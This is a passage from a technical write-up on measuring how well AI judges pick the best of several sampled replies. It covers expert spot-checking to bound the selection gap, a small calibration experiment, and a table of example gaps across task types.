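Experts can decide whether a reply is good enough to send, which turns an open-ended task into one with correct and incorrect answers. They need to search for a good reply among the other samples only when the chosen one is bad, because only a bad choice can add to the gap.

Take 200 prompts with 16 replies each. Checking everything would take 3,200 decisions. A smaller test could work like this:

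1. Experts check the 200 chosen replies and find 140 good ones, so selected accuracy is 70%.
2. For the other 60 prompts, they check five of the 15 rejected replies. They find at least one good reply for 24 prompts.
3. Coverage is therefore at least (140 + 24)/200 = 82%, and the gap is at least 12 points.

This takes 500 decisions. Checking one random reply per prompt adds at most 200 more and gives the random-choice baseline. If that baseline is 60%, recovery is at most (70 − 60)/(82 − 60) = 45%. It could be lower because the experts may have missed good replies, which would make coverage higher than 82%. All these figures also have sampling error because there are only 200 prompts.

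The experts will often miss good replies when they are rare. If only one of the 15 rejected replies is good, checking five finds it a third of the time. If three are good, checking five finds at least one 74% of the time. Checking the replies that a second judge scores highest may find more, and the result is still a valid minimum for the gap.

If experts wrongly accept 5% of bad replies, they will accept at least one in 23% of the pools where all five checked replies are bad. Across 60 such pools, this would add about 14 false misses, or 7 points, to the gap. A second expert should therefore confirm each good reply found among the rejected ones. The experts shouldn't know which reply the judge chose, since this could influence them.

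#### What ten labels can do

Asgari and colleagues tested much less expert help, using benchmark labels to imitate an expert who marks ten tasks in each domain. Six of the labels were used to propose changes to the judges, and the system adopted the changes only if they also improved the judges' agreement with the other four.

Success was 2.0 points higher with the calibrated judges than with newly written ones (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8). But the labels changed the judges in only the shop, one of the five domains, and most of the improvement came from the app tasks, where the labels left the judges unchanged. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the labels improved selection.

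Four labels are too few to show that a judge is good. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that is right 70% of the time would match all four labels 24% of the time. Ten labels can be enough to identify a very bad judge, but measuring a gap of a few percentage points takes hundreds of tasks.

#### Stating the assumption

An evaluator who tests a judge on a related task should state what they assume about the real one. For example, they might write that the judge recovered 60% of the possible gain on search questions with known answers, and that they assume it detects unsupported claims in research reports equally often. Experts can then test that assumption on a small sample of research reports. Readers would not see the assumption if the evaluator reported only "60% recovery".

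### Comparing types of task

The gaps below come from the experiments described above and in earlier sections. They are examples, because a different generator, judge or number of candidates could change any of them.

| Task | Tool available when choosing | Answer key afterwards | Example gap | What the gap can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Lean | Lean | 0 with Lean; 7.3 points for a judge without it, 5 proofs | Weak judging, if the judge can't use Lean |
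| Contest programs | Public tests | Larger hidden test suite | About 4 points with public tests and 8 with a judge, 5 programs | Weak tests or weak judging, depending on which made the choice |
| Software repairs | Usually none, or tests written by a model | Hidden tests | 3 to 12 points, 8 attempts | Weak judging or missing information about the code |
| Short-answer maths | Majority vote or judge | Known answers | 4 points with 8 answers; 57 with 10,000 | Weak selection, after allowing for lucky guesses |
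| Multiple-choice science | Majority vote or judge | Known options | 9 to 34 points on GPQA Diamond, 100 answers | Weak selection, but guessing can account for much of the gap |
| Written proofs | Judge | Expert or model graders | Depends heavily on the graders | Weak judging, if the marks are reliable |
| Web research | Majority vote or judge | Reference answers | 12 points, 16 runs | Weak selection or failure to compare evidence between runs |
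| General agent tasks | Judge | Final result or state of the system | 5 to 16 points, 4 attempts | Weak judging in that domain |
| Screen clicks | Agreement between clicks, or a judge | Area of the correct button | About 5 to 12 points with agreement, 8 clicks | The limits of agreement, unless a judge made the choice |
| Writing and chat | Judge | Ratings or expert checks | No standard gap, because rating scales differ | Disagreement with the raters, or missed good replies if experts check them |
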